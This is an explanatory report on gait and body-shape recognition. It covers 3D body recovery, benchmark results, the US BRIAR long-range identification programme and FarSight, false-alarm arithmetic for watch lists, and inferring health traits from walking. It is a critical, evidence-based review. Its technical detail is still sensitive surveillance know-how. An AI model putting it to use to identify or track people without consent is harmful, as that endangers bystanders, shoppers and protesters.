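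To search a gallery, the system measures how far the probe's signature lies from each stored one and ranks the stored people by distance. *MimicGait* (2025), for example, uses ordinary straight-line distance. The network learns to produce useful signatures from clips of people whose identities are known. A common training penalty, the triplet loss, compares a clip Q with another clip G of the same person and a clip I of someone else:

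loss = max(0, m + d(Q, G)² − d(Q, I)²)

Here d is the distance between two signatures and m is a margin, often 0.2. With that margin, if the squared distance is 0.3 between two signatures of the same person and 0.4 between signatures of different people, the loss is 0.1, and training adjusts the network to move the different people's signatures apart. The loss reaches zero when the squared distance between different people is at least 0.2 greater than the squared distance for the same person. Researchers test the network on people who were not in the training data.

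Keeping only the largest values discards the order of the frames and much of the movement. GaitSet, an influential recogniser from 2019, treats a clip as an unordered set of pictures. Zheng, Liu and colleagues tested it on video from a supermarket in *Gait Recognition in the Wild with Dense 3D Representations and A Benchmark* (2022). GaitSet had a rank-1 accuracy of 42.6 percent, while several newer methods that use the order of frames scored between 12.2 and 42.2 percent. The researchers suggest that shoppers stop, turn and change speed too often for the timing to help. A good score on a gait benchmark is therefore weak evidence that software has learned how someone walks, because it may have learned their build, hairstyle or coat instead.

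### What the network receives

Silhouettes are easy to produce, work at low resolution, and remove colour and texture. But they include the outline of clothing and carried objects, and they change with the camera angle. *DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that most small patches of a silhouette are entirely black or entirely white, so they give the network almost no information.

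Joint coordinates usually reduce each frame to 17 points. A coat affects these points less than it affects an outline, but they have generally been the least accurate input. A 3D mesh describes both build and pose, which should help software compare a front view with a side view. Most systems use the SMPL parameters instead of the mesh itself, and *Combo-Gait* (2025) cites their compactness as the reason for its choice.

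Pose parameters leave out height and girth. In principle, a tall person and a short person who bend their knees equally get the same value for the knee. But gait recognition from these parameters depends entirely on how accurately the body-recovery software estimates the joints.

*On Denoising Walking Videos for Gait Recognition* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent trend towards networks that take the original video as input, because silhouettes and poses often contain too little detail for high accuracy. These networks learn to filter out distractions such as the colour of a jacket. BigGait, one of the best known of these large networks, needs 869 billion arithmetic operations for a 30-frame clip, about ten times as many as DeepGaitV2, a strong silhouette recogniser.

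### The first recognisers built on recovered bodies

In 2020, Li, Makihara and colleagues joined the HMR body-recovery network to a gait recogniser and trained the two together (*End-to-end Model-based Gait Recognition*). HMR estimates a SMPL body in each of 15 frames, and the system averages the ten shape parameters over the clip. Training penalises bodies whose outlines differ from the person's silhouette and joints that move out of place, as in SRI's later HMID system. It also penalises sudden changes of pose and differences between the shape parameters of different clips of the same person.

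On OU-MVLP, a set of laboratory recordings with 5,154 people reserved for testing, the ten shape parameters alone had a rank-1 accuracy of 96.7 percent, averaged over 16 combinations of camera angle. The sequence of joint positions alone, which also reveals limb lengths, reached 88.8 percent, and GaitSet reached 92.6 percent. The recovered body helped most when the two cameras faced the person from very different directions. When the directions differed by 90 degrees, shape reached 91.4 percent and GaitSet 79.8 percent.

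These scores are far higher than HMID achieved with the same ten parameters, but OU-MVLP is a much easier test because each person walks in only one outfit. The penalty for mismatched silhouettes also pushes the shape parameters to describe that outfit's outline. On CASIA-B, a smaller laboratory dataset with 50 test subjects, shape parameters from the original HMR had a rank-1 accuracy of 4.1 percent, barely above the 2 percent expected from guessing. Training raised it to 97.5 percent. After such training, the ten numbers are better understood as an identity code than as body measurements. Accuracy fell to 75.1 percent when people wore coats, even though Li and colleagues trained a separate model for that condition.

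### A dataset from a supermarket

Zheng and colleagues moved the experiment out of the laboratory with Gait3D, a dataset recorded by 39 cameras in a large supermarket. They used two randomly chosen two-hour periods from each of seven days, about 1,090 hours of video in all. The management authorised the research, and the paper states that everyone recorded was told that the data was for research only. It does not mention asking each shopper for consent.

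To work out which clips showed the same shopper, the team used existing re-identification software to group similar-looking people, and then human annotators removed mistakes. They discarded anyone who appeared in only one clip, leaving 4,000 people and 25,309 clips. This probably limits how often a shopper's clothes change within the dataset, because the software would tend to put someone who returned in a different outfit into a separate group.

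Their recogniser, SMPLGait, uses a 3D body to correct for the camera angle. One branch extracts a grid of features F from each silhouette. The other takes the pose, shape and camera parameters of the SMPL body in the same frame and computes a second grid, G. The system then combines them:

F′ = F · (I + G)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves F unchanged, so G acts as a learned correction. This correction is meant to make features from front and side views of the same person similar.

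On the 1,000 people reserved for testing, rank-1 accuracy was 47.7 percent with silhouettes alone and 53.2 percent when the 3D body was added. With images at half the resolution, adding the 3D body raised accuracy from 42.9 to 46.3 percent. Methods that used only joint coordinates did much worse. One scored 6.25 percent and another 0.24 percent, which is close to guessing.

### The objection from OpenGait

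Fan and colleagues suspected that additions such as the 3D body looked useful only because the networks they were added to were weak. They repeated the SMPLGait experiment at the lower resolution, first with the original silhouette branch and then with the stronger one from GaitBase:

| Silhouette branch | Without 3D body | With 3D body |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.9% | 46.3% |
| GaitBase | 56.5% | 55.2% |

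Adding the 3D body to the stronger silhouette branch lowered rank-1 accuracy by 1.3 points and raised rank-5 accuracy from 75.2 to 75.7 percent. The rank-1 loss amounts to 13 of 1,000 probes, which could be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that the 3D body added nothing than that it did harm. Improving the silhouette branch raised accuracy by 13.6 points, four times as much as adding the 3D body to the weaker branch.

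Fan and colleagues offered several possible explanations. SMPL describes a body with only a few dozen numbers, perhaps too few to capture subtle differences in gait. Its developers did not design it to distinguish people, so it might need retraining for that purpose, as Li and colleagues had done. In 2022, it was also still difficult for software to recover an accurate body from one ordinary camera outside the laboratory.

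Additions other than the 3D body have also failed. GaitPart, a silhouette method, processes horizontal bands of the image separately. This improves its accuracy on CASIA-B, but on Gait3D, removing the feature raised rank-1 accuracy from 29.2 to 36.2 percent. Fan and colleagues blame the field's habit of tuning methods on laboratory recordings, in some cases with only 50 people in the test.

### Recognising people from joint angles alone

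*MHRGait*, published in July 2026, revisited the question with much better body recovery. SAM 3, Meta's video-tracking software, follows the person and outlines them in every frame. SAM 3D Body then estimates 389 numbers per frame. The system keeps 184 of them, 76 for the body and 108 for the hands, and discards those that are always zero or that describe the direction the person faces, bone lengths, or surface shape. Neither SAM 3 nor SAM 3D Body is trained to tell people apart.

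The recogniser sorts the 184 numbers into eight anatomical groups, such as the left leg and foot. Within each frame, it shares information among the six body groups, because arm swing, leg movement and torso rotation are coordinated, and separately between the two hands. It then compares neighbouring frames and condenses the clip into two lists of 256 numbers, one for the body and one for the hands. On SUSTech1K, a set of outdoor recordings of 1,050 people, the full version had a rank-1 accuracy of 67.8 percent, compared with 42.1 percent for a similar network without the grouping.

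The table compares this result with those for other inputs. The CCPG dataset contains 200 people, recorded in different clothes or carrying a bag, and half of them are used for testing. The CCPG scores are averages over these clothing and bag conditions.

| Input | Method | SUSTech1K | CCPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint coordinates | GPGait++ | 48.8% | 55.2% |
| Joints drawn as an image | SkeletonGait | 50.1% | 60.4% |
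| MHR pose | MHRGait | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Silhouettes | DeepGaitV2 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Dense body points | DPGait | 85.8% | 92.7% |
| Raw images | BigGait | not given | 87.2% |

Joint angles alone can identify the right person about two times in three on these datasets. This is notable because the system discards height and girth, but silhouettes are still much more accurate.

MHRGait reports the best results among the pose-based and other body-model methods it compares, but the comparison omits DPGait. *Beyond Sparse Keypoints* (Lang, Hou and Huang, 2025) introduces DPGait, which adds many more points to the usual skeleton, some to capture movement and others, inspired by mesh recovery, to describe the body's surface. DPGait scores 18 points higher than MHRGait on SUSTech1K. Since DPGait includes build and MHRGait excludes it, the gap is a further sign that gait recognition depends heavily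 on build.

Hand pose was surprisingly informative. On CCPG, it gave a rank-1 accuracy of 39.8 percent by itself, compared with 1 percent for guessing. Body pose alone reached 55.5 percent, and the two together reached 68.2 percent. Some of this accuracy may not come from movement, because the recogniser can also learn errors that SAM 3D Body makes repeatedly on a particular person's hands or sleeves.

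The recogniser itself is very small, with 2.76 million parameters. It needs 0.69 billion operations for a 30-frame clip, less than a hundredth as many as DeepGaitV2. Preparing its input is the slow part. Tracking a person and recovering their pose took about 92 milliseconds per frame on CCPG, compared with 12 for extracting a silhouette. An hour of video showing one person at 25 frames per second would take about 2.3 hours to prepare for MHRGait and 19 minutes for a silhouette recogniser. Faster versions of SAM 3D Body could narrow that gap, with some loss of accuracy.

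### Adding pose to silhouettes

A second system, MHRGait++, combines MHR pose with DeepGaitV2. Both parts train together, and each computes its own distance between two clips. The table gives rank-1 accuracy for each SUSTech1K condition.

| Condition | Silhouettes alone | With MHR pose |
|---|---|---|
| Normal walking | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Bag | 84.1% | 92.0% |
| Changed clothes | 53.4% | 71.8% |
| Carrying an object | 81.3% | 89.8% |
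| Umbrella | 86.1% | 92.4% |
| Uniform | 84.8% | 92.7% |
| Partly hidden | 88.5% | 96.5% |
| Night | 28.8% | 57.2% |
| Overall | 82.3% | 90.6% |

The largest gains came where silhouettes work worst, which is with long garments and in the dark. A long garment changes a person's outline but leaves the bend of the knee much the same, and in the dark the outline tends to break up. Some of the gain at night may come from SAM 3, which finds and outlines the person before SAM 3D Body estimates the pose. Testing DeepGaitV2 with outlines from SAM 3 would show how much of the gain comes from better outlines.

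MHRGait++ started from a stronger version of the silhouette model DeepGaitV2 than the one Lin and colleagues list at 77.4 percent on SUSTech1K, so a weak baseline does not explain the improvement.

How the system combines the two distances matters about as much as the pose itself. The final distance is

D = (1 − α) · D_silhouette + α · D_pose

where α is the weight given to pose. DeepGaitV2 produces 16 lists of numbers and the pose network two, so the usual method of averaging all 18 gives pose a weight of one ninth. With that weight, overall accuracy was 84.9 percent, only 2.6 points better than silhouettes alone. With equal weights it was 90.6 percent. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 also did well, at 88.4 and 90.0 percent, so the result does not depend on a finely tuned setting.

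This largely answers OpenGait's objection, since a recovered body can improve a strong silhouette recogniser without the body-recovery software being retrained first. But MHRGait changed the body model, the accuracy of recovery, the use of hands and the method of combination together, so it is hard to tell which of them OpenGait's experiment lacked. It also did not repeat the test on Gait3D, where the objection arose. To protect shoppers' privacy, Zheng and colleagues released silhouettes, poses and meshes from the supermarket but not the video, which other researchers would need to run SAM 3D Body.

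MHRGait++ also improved accuracy much less on CCGR-MINI, a dataset of 970 people with 33 viewpoints and 53 conditions that mix clothing, bags, walking speed and types of ground. Pose alone gave a rank-1 accuracy of 10.9 percent. Adding pose to DeepGaitV2 raised accuracy from 39.4 to 41.6 percent, almost the same as the best silhouette-only method, which reached 41.5 percent.

*DPAGait* (November 2026) gives some evidence on how much of the benefit requires 3D information. Lin and colleagues drew the person's 2D skeleton, with traces of its recent movement, inside each silhouette. Separately, they added SMPL pose parameters, which either came with the dataset or were recovered with ROMP, a 2021 system.

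| Dataset | Silhouettes | Silhouettes + SMPL pose | Silhouettes + 2D skeleton | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUSTech1K | 77.4% | 82.5% | 81.3% | 85.6% |
| CCPG | 83.3% | 84.8% | 85.9% | 86.4% |
| Gait3D | 74.4% | 74.5% | 81.1% | 81.6% |

On Gait3D, the 2D skeleton added 6.7 points and the 3D pose added almost nothing, which is consistent with OpenGait. SUSTech1K was the only dataset where 3D pose added more than about a point when the 2D skeleton was already included. MHRGait++ gained more from 3D pose than this system did on both SUSTech1K and CCPG, which suggests that newer recovery methods help, though the two systems also combine their inputs differently.

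### When the cameras and people change

Benchmarks usually train and test a recogniser on different people from the same dataset, recorded by the same cameras. A buyer who installs a finished system somewhere new has no such advantage. MHRGait imitates this by training on CCPG and testing on SUSTech1K:

| Recogniser | Trained on SUSTech1K | Trained on CCPG |
|---|---|---|
| MHRGait (pose) | 67.8% | 13.7% |
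| DeepGaitV2 (silhouettes) | 82.3% | 38.4% |
| MHRGait++ (both) | 90.6% | 66.5% |

Pose alone transferred badly, yet it improved the silhouette recogniser by 28 points, possibly because it only had to separate the few people whose outlines look alike, which is easier than searching the whole gallery. Pose alone may have transferred badly partly because CCPG has only 100 people for training. Another system, Gait-X, which uses silhouettes and raw images, scored higher still on this test, at 73.4 percent.

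Pose transferred better when MHRGait was trained on CCPG and tested on a re-processed version of CASIA-B, where it averaged 68.7 percent, slightly above DeepGaitV2's 64.0 percent. Gait models seem to transfer more easily to laboratory footage than from it. Zheng and colleagues trained GaitSet on Gait3D and got 97.8 percent on OU-LP, an older laboratory dataset. When they trained it on OU-LP and tested it on Gait3D, they got 6.1 percent.

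Lin and colleagues' transfer tests also show how much a recogniser can rely on clothes. Their full system, trained on Gait3D and tested on CCPG, ranked the right person first 83.8 percent of the time when people carried a bag, but 15.0 percent of the time when they changed their whole outfit. One would expect this gap if shoppers in Gait3D seldom change clothes between clips, because the network could then learn to identify people by their outfits.

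### From a benchmark to a street

In older benchmarks, people walked a set course past fixed cameras. CSTL, a silhouette method from 2021, scored 98.0 percent for normal walking on CASIA-B and 11.7 percent on Gait3D. Most methods that Fan and colleagues compared scored more than 40 points lower on outdoor or public datasets than on indoor ones. Newer benchmarks are more realistic, but finding a person in them is still easier than it would be on a street.

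Nearly all of these tests use closed-set search, in which the person sought is always in the gallery. Li and colleagues removed probes from OU-MVLP if the person had no clip in the gallery. Zheng and colleagues call their test "open-set" because the people in it did not appear in training. Every probe still has a match, since they had discarded shoppers seen only once. *MMGait* (2026) makes the search harder by adding many more clips of other people to the gallery, from every angle and condition, but the gallery still always includes the person sought.

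Most people who pass a street camera are not in the gallery, so the software needs a threshold to avoid identifying each of them as someone else. Rank-1 accuracy does not measure how well a threshold would work. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) makes the same criticism of academic research on face recognition and adds that thresholds are often unreliable in practice. Some developers now train their systems for this problem. The system in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) is trained on simulated searches in which some of the people are missing from the gallery.

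Li and colleagues also tested verification. On OU-MVLP, their equal error rate was only 0.19 percent, meaning that at one threshold the software wrongly rejected 0.19 percent of genuine pairs and wrongly accepted the same percentage of impostor pairs. If an operator used that threshold with a watchlist of 1,000 people, each passer-by who was not on the list would produce about 1.9 false matches on average. If the errors were independent, about 85 percent of these passers-by would set off an alarm. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the people on the list. The error rate also comes from a laboratory where nobody changed clothes.

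### Ageing, injury, shoes and unequal errors

MHRGait's four benchmarks cover differences in clothes, bags and other carried objects, umbrellas, lighting, obstructions, viewpoint, walking speed and the ground underfoot. MHRGait does not list ageing, injury or footwear among these conditions. Gait3D covers a single week. HMID's accuracy fell sharply over a six-month gap, though probably not because of ageing.

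A limp or high heels would probably reduce the accuracy of a pose-based recogniser more than that of one that also uses build. Both change the joint angles directly, and MHRGait discards bone lengths, which would stay the same. Deliberate changes to a person's walk raise a similar problem. Lin and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both describe gait as hard to disguise, but the benchmark conditions they describe do not include people trying to walk differently.

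There is much less evidence on demographic error for gait than for faces. *Biometrics* (2021), a survey, notes that most studies of bias in biometrics concern faces, and that all 106 face recognition algorithms in one US government evaluation varied in accuracy with sex, race and age. MHRGait lists demographic bias as future work. Zheng and colleagues describe the ages and sexes in Gait3D as "relatively balanced", but that does not guarantee equal error rates. Researchers could measure error rates by sex and age on GREW, a dataset of about 26,000 people filmed in a large public area, because it labels each person's sex and age group, with 14 age groups in all.

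SAM 3D Body is less accurate on very thin and very heavy people, and perhaps on children. MHRGait acknowledges that errors in the recovered pose can carry through to recognition. This is a reason to check how well recognisers that depend on body recovery work on these groups. The errors could make these people harder to recognise, or easier if the same errors recur every time.

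## Identification at long range

Most of the body and gait tests described so far place the camera fairly close and search only for people already in the gallery. A US intelligence research programme has run harder tests, with cameras up to a kilometre away and searches for people who may not be in the gallery. FarSight, one of two systems to reach the programme's final phase, usually puts the right person on a shortlist of 20 even when the face is unusable. If used with a watch list, however, it would miss most of the people on the list, and nearly all of its alarms would be false.

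### The BRIAR programme

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence community, runs the Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range programme (BRIAR). Its parent body, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, announced the programme in *IARPA Launches New Biometric Technology Research Program* (2022). Work began in November 2021, according to IARPA's web page *BRIAR*. The aim was software that can combine face, gait and body shape to identify people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, or from watchtowers and drones that look down at 20 degrees or more. IARPA intends the results to support counterterrorism, border security, and the protection of military forces, transport facilities and other critical infrastructure.

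*BRIAR Program Tackles Thorny Biometrics Challenges*, an article from the US military communications association AFCEA, describes BRIAR as a four-year effort in three phases. In the talk *Biometric Recognition*, FarSight's lead researcher, Xiaoming Liu, says the first phase had seven full teams and two partial ones, the second had five teams, and the third had two. The last two were Michigan State University, which leads FarSight, and the company Systems & Technology Research (STR).

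The research phase has probably ended. IARPA planned for 48 months, which would have ended in November 2025, while Liu gives the length as four and a half years, which would mean spring 2026. IARPA's page still lists both teams and gives no closing date. New papers are still appearing. CVF's *CVPR 2026 Biometrics Workshop* (2026) lists one on the BRIAR dataset that covers six rounds of data collection, up from four in *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* (Jager, Cornett and colleagues, 2025).

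### Recording people from a kilometre away

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, assembled the main dataset. The first version, described in *Expanding Accurate Person Recognition to New Altitudes and Ranges*, held more than 350,000 still images and 1,300 hours of video of about 1,000 people. The equipment included commercial surveillance cameras, specialised long-range cameras and drones. By April 2026, *AttriBE*, a study of what body-recognition networks encode, had used BRIAR images of 2,077 people.

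As in the HMID experiment, software has to match outdoor probes to an indoor gallery in which people wear different clothes. The probes are taken from up to 1,000 metres away and up to 50 degrees above the horizontal. Over such distances, moving air bends the light unevenly, so the image blurs and ripples. Plants and other objects often hide people's feet or legs.

The subjects are volunteers who consented under ethics board rules. Their records include date of birth, sex and weight, according to *Whole-body Detection, Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range* (2023), which describes another team's system. *GaitFace* (2026), which introduces a rival dataset, argues that access to BRIAR is so restricted that many researchers cannot reproduce its results. Michigan State has released its own contribution, which contains recordings of 452 people.

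### Fitting 3D bodies to distant video

One BRIAR team tried the most direct use of human mesh recovery, fitting SMPL bodies to the long-range video and recognising people from the fitted parameters alone (Pamplona Segundo, Hill and Sarkar, *Long range gait matching using 3D body fitting with gait-specific motion constraints*, 2023). They started from VIBE, a network that recovers a body in every frame of a video. VIBE got people's build about right but often failed to capture their walking motion, so a walking person could appear to be almost standing still. The team therefore added a second network, trained on 811 motion-capture recordings of walking, to penalise unnatural movement.

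Their system, GaitVIBE, averages the ten shape parameters over the video, summarises the sequence of joint rotations separately, and merges the two into a signature of 512 numbers. The team trained it on 158 people from BRIAR and tested it on probes of 44 others, with galleries of different sizes. The table compares it with GaitSet, the silhouette method from 2019.

| People in gallery | GaitSet, rank-1 | GaitVIBE, rank-1 | GaitSet, rank-10 | GaitVIBE, rank-10 |
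|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 15.3% | 23.0% | 51.4% | 72.1% |
| 100 | 11.6% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 58.5% |
| 200 | 5.8% | 9.4% | 30.2% | 45.6% |
| 375 | 4.2% | 6.8% | 21.7% | 33.9% |

The 3D body did better than silhouettes at every size. Outlines are hard to extract at long range, whereas a body model can fill in what the image leaves unclear. But both methods were still weak, and the true rates are slightly lower than those in the table, because the team left out the 106 probes, out of 1,599, that neither method could process. Training for identification may have turned GaitVIBE's shape parameters into an identity code, as with the gait recogniser that Li and colleagues built on HMR.

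GaitVIBE's accuracy did not fall steadily with distance. With all 375 people in the gallery, its rank-10 accuracy was 43.8 percent at 100 metres and 28.6 percent at 500 metres. The lowest result, 15.9 percent, came at 200 metres. Pamplona Segundo and colleagues attribute it to the camera's colours and to obstructions that hid people's legs.

The same system scored between 97 and 100 percent in all 12 tests on USF HumanID, an older outdoor dataset. But there the researchers trained and tested the network on the same people.

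### How FarSight works

*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* describes the 2025 version of FarSight, which combines separate recognisers for face, gait and body shape. Its first module finds people and follows them through the video. One detector draws boxes around faces and bodies and pairs each face with its body. It sometimes mistook traffic cones for people, so a second detector has to confirm each body. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame. It also stores features from small patches of each person's image so it can correct itself if it swaps two people who cross paths.

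The second module is meant to undo the effects of turbulence, but only on the face. Restoration software can invent facial details that belong to someone else, so FarSight trains the module jointly with a face recogniser, which penalises changes that make a person harder to identify. A small classifier skips restoration when it seems unlikely to help. The benefit was modest. In a test of face recognition alone, at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the system missed 52.4 percent of enrolled people without restoration, 50.1 percent with restoration and the classifier, and 49.9 percent with joint training.

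The third module computes three signatures for each person, one each for face, gait and body shape. The face network uses the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, which helps when the software has cropped a blurred face badly. The gait and body-shape networks use images of the whole person.

The last module compares each signature with the gallery and combines the three resulting scores. A quality estimator rates the face image with a weight w between 0 and 1, and the final score is a blend:

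S = w · E₁(s) + (1 − w) · E₂(s)

Here s holds the face, gait and body-shape scores. E₁ and E₂ are small networks that combine these scores, and training encourages E₁ to rely on the face and E₂ on the body. For example, if E₁ gives a gallery entry 0.8 and E₂ gives it 0.4, the final score is 0.76 for a clear face with w = 0.9 and 0.44 for a poor one with w = 0.1. On an earlier version of the BRIAR test, when faces were visible, the miss rate was 42.9 percent with this method and 49.1 percent with a simpler way of combining the scores. When faces were unusable, the method barely changed verification accuracy.

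### Where 3D information enters

FarSight's developers use 3D information only to train its body-shape network, CLIP3DReID. The system does not recover a 3D body from the footage it searches, although Biometric Update's *Whole-body biometric recognition* describes it as generating a 3D model.

That training has three parts. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, first labels each person using 16 pairs of opposite phrases, such as "muscular" and "slender". The body-shape network then learns to produce features that agree with CLIP's features for the image and the chosen phrases. Finally, it trains on synthetic pictures of SMPL bodies, which helps its features reflect differences in 3D build. After training, the developers keep only the image network, which turns a picture of a person into 2,048 numbers. SEAS, described earlier, also uses the 3D body only for training.

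The gait network, BigGait, uses no mesh. It passes each frame through DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model. One branch then removes the background, another keeps information about body shape, and a third smooths away texture such as clothing patterns. An improved version of GaitBase turns the result into a signature. "Gait" in FarSight's results therefore includes build as well as movement.

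The earlier version of FarSight relied more heavily on 3D. *FarSight* (Liu, Ashbaugh and colleagues, 2023) describes a body-shape network that learned from 3D scans to separate a person's naked shape from their pose and clothes. It too skipped the full reconstruction when matching people. The 2025 version is much more accurate, but the developers changed the design and the training data together, and they do not report a test of CLIP3DReID inside FarSight without its 3D component, so it is impossible to tell how much 3D information contributes to the 2025 results.

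Comparing BigGait with GaitVIBE also does not settle whether a mesh helps. BigGait accepts 61.2 percent of genuine pairs at a FAR of 0.1 percent, while GaitVIBE accepts 18.1 percent at a FAR of 1 percent, which is an easier test. But the FarSight team trained BigGait on recordings of 3,194 people from BRIAR and its research teams, about 20 times as many people as GaitVIBE had, and added two public gait datasets.

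Other teams in BRIAR research also worked without a 3D body. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2022) combined silhouettes with ordinary images in *Multi-Modal Human Authentication Using Silhouettes, Gait and RGB*. They also built a component that tracks the movement of the knees, but switched it off for outdoor video because software could not locate the knees reliably enough.

### Results when the face is unusable

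The hardest FarSight test uses video taken from long distances or steep angles, in which the face is hidden, too small or otherwise unusable. Each gallery holds about 883 people, most of whom never appear in the probes. Random guessing would give a rank-20 accuracy of about 2 percent.

| System | TAR at 0.1% FAR | Rank-20 accuracy | Enrolled people missed at 1% FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 30.7% | 42.9% | 82.5% |
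| Gait | 61.2% | 90.6% | 78.3% |
| Body shape | 47.8% | 79.1% | 86.6% |
| All three | 65.0% | 91.0% | 69.3% |
| FarSight 1.0, all three | 30.9% | 62.0% | 91.1% |

Gait alone places the right person in the top 20 in nine cases out of ten, but it misses almost four in five enrolled people in open-set search, where the person being searched for may not be enrolled. Producing a shortlist is much easier because the right person only has to rank near the top, even if the match is weak. In open-set search, the match must also exceed a score that strangers almost never reach.

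The threshold has to be strict because any of a stranger's 883 comparisons can cause a false alarm. If the comparisons were independent, an FPIR of 1 percent would allow only about one false match in 88,000 comparisons. The verification test allows one in 1,000, a rate at which about 59 percent of strangers would set off an alarm.

Combining all three signatures is barely better than gait alone for making a shortlist, but it reduces open-set misses by nine percentage points. Visible faces help more. On distant or elevated video in which the face is at least 20 pixels high, the combined system misses 44.9 percent of enrolled people, and its rank-20 accuracy is 95.5 percent.

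Liu reports that the system's rank-20 accuracy on one version of the BRIAR test rose from 62.8 percent in December 2022 to 68.7 percent in February 2024 and 82.6 percent in August 2024. The summary of the 2025 paper mixes improvements from two conditions. The 34.1-point gain in verification comes from video with unusable faces, while the 17.8-point gain in rank-20 accuracy and the 34.3-point fall in open-set misses come from video with visible faces. With unusable faces, rank-20 accuracy rose by 29 points and open-set misses fell by 21.8 points.

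Newer components may have improved on these results. Liu lists GaitMax, a 2026 gait recogniser, and FusionAgent, in which a multimodal language model selects which face, gait and body recognisers to use and when to stop. SapiensID, from 2025, is a single network meant to compare images that show different parts of the body in different poses. Its developers built a dataset of four million images of 263,920 people for it.

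FarSight's best-known independent result comes from a test of face recognition only, so it provides no evidence about recognising people by their bodies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the test on BRIAR video, with one frontal photograph of each person in the gallery. At an FPIR of 1 percent, FarSight missed 32 percent of enrolled people, compared with 54 percent for STR and 53 and 66 percent for two commercial systems. The 32 percent figure can't be compared directly with the 44.9 percent above because the galleries differ.

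### A watch-list example

Suppose a camera watches for people on a list of 883, and 50,000 people who are not on the list walk past in a day, along with one who is. Their faces are unusable, and the operator sets FarSight's threshold for an FPIR of 1 percent. The expected numbers of alarms are:

false alarms = 50,000 × 0.01 = 500

correct alarms = 1 × (1 − 0.693) = 0.307

Only about one alarm in 1,630 would therefore be correct. The system would find the listed person on about 30 percent of days, or 55 percent if faces were visible. Even with visible faces, there would still be 500 false alarms, and about one alarm in 900 would be correct.

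The calculation assumes that software searches for each passer-by once and that the test's error rates hold at the new site. The false-alarm rate comes from a small sample. BRIAR's testers split 424 people between two galleries, so each person can act as a stranger to the gallery that omits them. With 1,619 clips, an FPIR of 1 percent corresponds to at most about 16 false alarms. With so few errors in the test, the same threshold could easily produce false alarms at half or twice that rate in a street.

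The assumed hit rate may also be too high. The test's simple gallery contains, on average, about 90 photographs and 11 videos of each person. A watch list made from passport or police photographs would contain no walking footage, so an operator could not use gait until someone had recorded the listed person walking. People on a watch list may also try to avoid recognition. *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) points out that neither BRIAR research nor FarSight has evaluated resistance to spoofing.

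### Why smaller searches work better

The same system is more useful when the list is short. At a fixed threshold, a longer list produces more false alarms but does not change the chance of recognising a listed person. If comparisons are independent, a list of ten people in the example would produce about six false alarms a day, and about one alarm in 20 would be correct. A list of 10,000 would produce about 5,400 false alarms a day. Real comparisons are not fully independent, because some people resemble many others, but a longer list would still produce more false alarms.

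Limits on place and time help for the same reason. Suppose an investigator has good footage of one person and knows that they entered a building during an hour when 500 other people did. The software makes only one comparison for each clip, so the investigator can use the looser threshold from the verification test. FarSight would have a 65 percent chance of finding the person and would produce 0.5 false matches on average. Over many such searches, slightly more than half of the matches would be correct.

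Human review can also turn a shortlist into a useful lead. If someone on video must be one of 883 known employees, FarSight narrows the list to 20 people and includes the right one about 91 percent of the time. A reviewer can then rule people out with other evidence, such as work schedules. But the shortlist always contains at least 19 innocent people, and all 20 are innocent if the person on video is not an employee. Looking at the footage again may not help the reviewer identify the person, since *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, describes identifying people from the air as very difficult even for humans.

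Review is less practical for a large watch list. If each alarm took one minute to check, the 500 false alarms from a single camera would occupy one person for more than eight hours a day.

The computing requirements also suit searches of recorded video better than live monitoring. FarSight processes about seven frames of high-definition video per second on eight graphics cards, so an hour of video recorded at 25 frames per second takes about three and a half hours to process. Storage is much less of an obstacle, because all three signatures for one person take up 0.041 megabytes, and a gallery of ten million people would fit in about 410 gigabytes.

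## What recovered bodies reveal without a name

A watch list helps only someone who is looking for particular people. Many operators would rather know something about whoever is in view, such as whether a shopper is about to steal or a job applicant is ill. They can act on a guess without learning the person's name. A guard can follow the shopper, and an employer can turn down the applicant after filming them walk in. Neither person is likely to find out that software scored them, so neither can dispute the score.

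Linking two sightings of an unnamed person can also do harm. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) gives the example of an oppressive state that records people on their way to a protest. Its militia can later wait at the same place and confront them when they pass on an ordinary walk. The example concerns Wi-Fi recordings, but gait recognition from cameras could serve the same purpose.

### From a pose sequence to a score

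Software that infers attributes such as a person's age or whether they have a diagnosis of depression starts, like gait recognition, by condensing a sequence of poces into features. These can be measurements a clinician would recognise, such as step length, or numbers that a neural network has learned to compute. A developer then collects recordings of people for whom the attribute is already known and trains a second model to predict it from the features.

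For a yes-or-no question, the second model is often a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature, each w is a weight learned from the labelled people, b is a constant, and p is a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a model for unsteady walking uses one feature, the variation in time between steps, with b = −3 and w₁ = 2. Someone with x₁ = 1 scores 0.27, and someone with x₁ = 2 scores 0.73. The operator then chooses how high a score must be to trigger an action affecting the person.

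The labels limit what such a model can learn. Scales supply the label for weight, but the label "suspicious" is somebody's opinion.

### The Weizmann gait model

In November 2026, researchers at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel published an unusually broad test of what movement reveals, in *Nature Medicine*. According to Öz (2026), in *The Way You Walk Could Reveal Clues to Your Liver And Sleep*, they recorded 3,328 adults and found statistically significant associations between movement and 1,887 of 3,210 health characteristics, including laboratory results, body measurements, illnesses and habits. An earlier preprint by Gabet, Kohn and colleagues (2026), *A Gait Foundation Model Predicts Multi-System Health Phenotypes from 3D Skeletal Motion*, explains the method in detail and reports 1,980 associations in 3,414 people.

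Participants performed five tasks in about ten minutes. They walked on a treadmill at 3 km/h and then at their own pace, walked in place, repeatedly stood up from a chair, and stood still with their eyes closed. A depth camera, which measures how far away each point is, faced them and located 32 joints 30 times a second. The team discarded six hand joints that the camera did not locate reliably, leaving 26.

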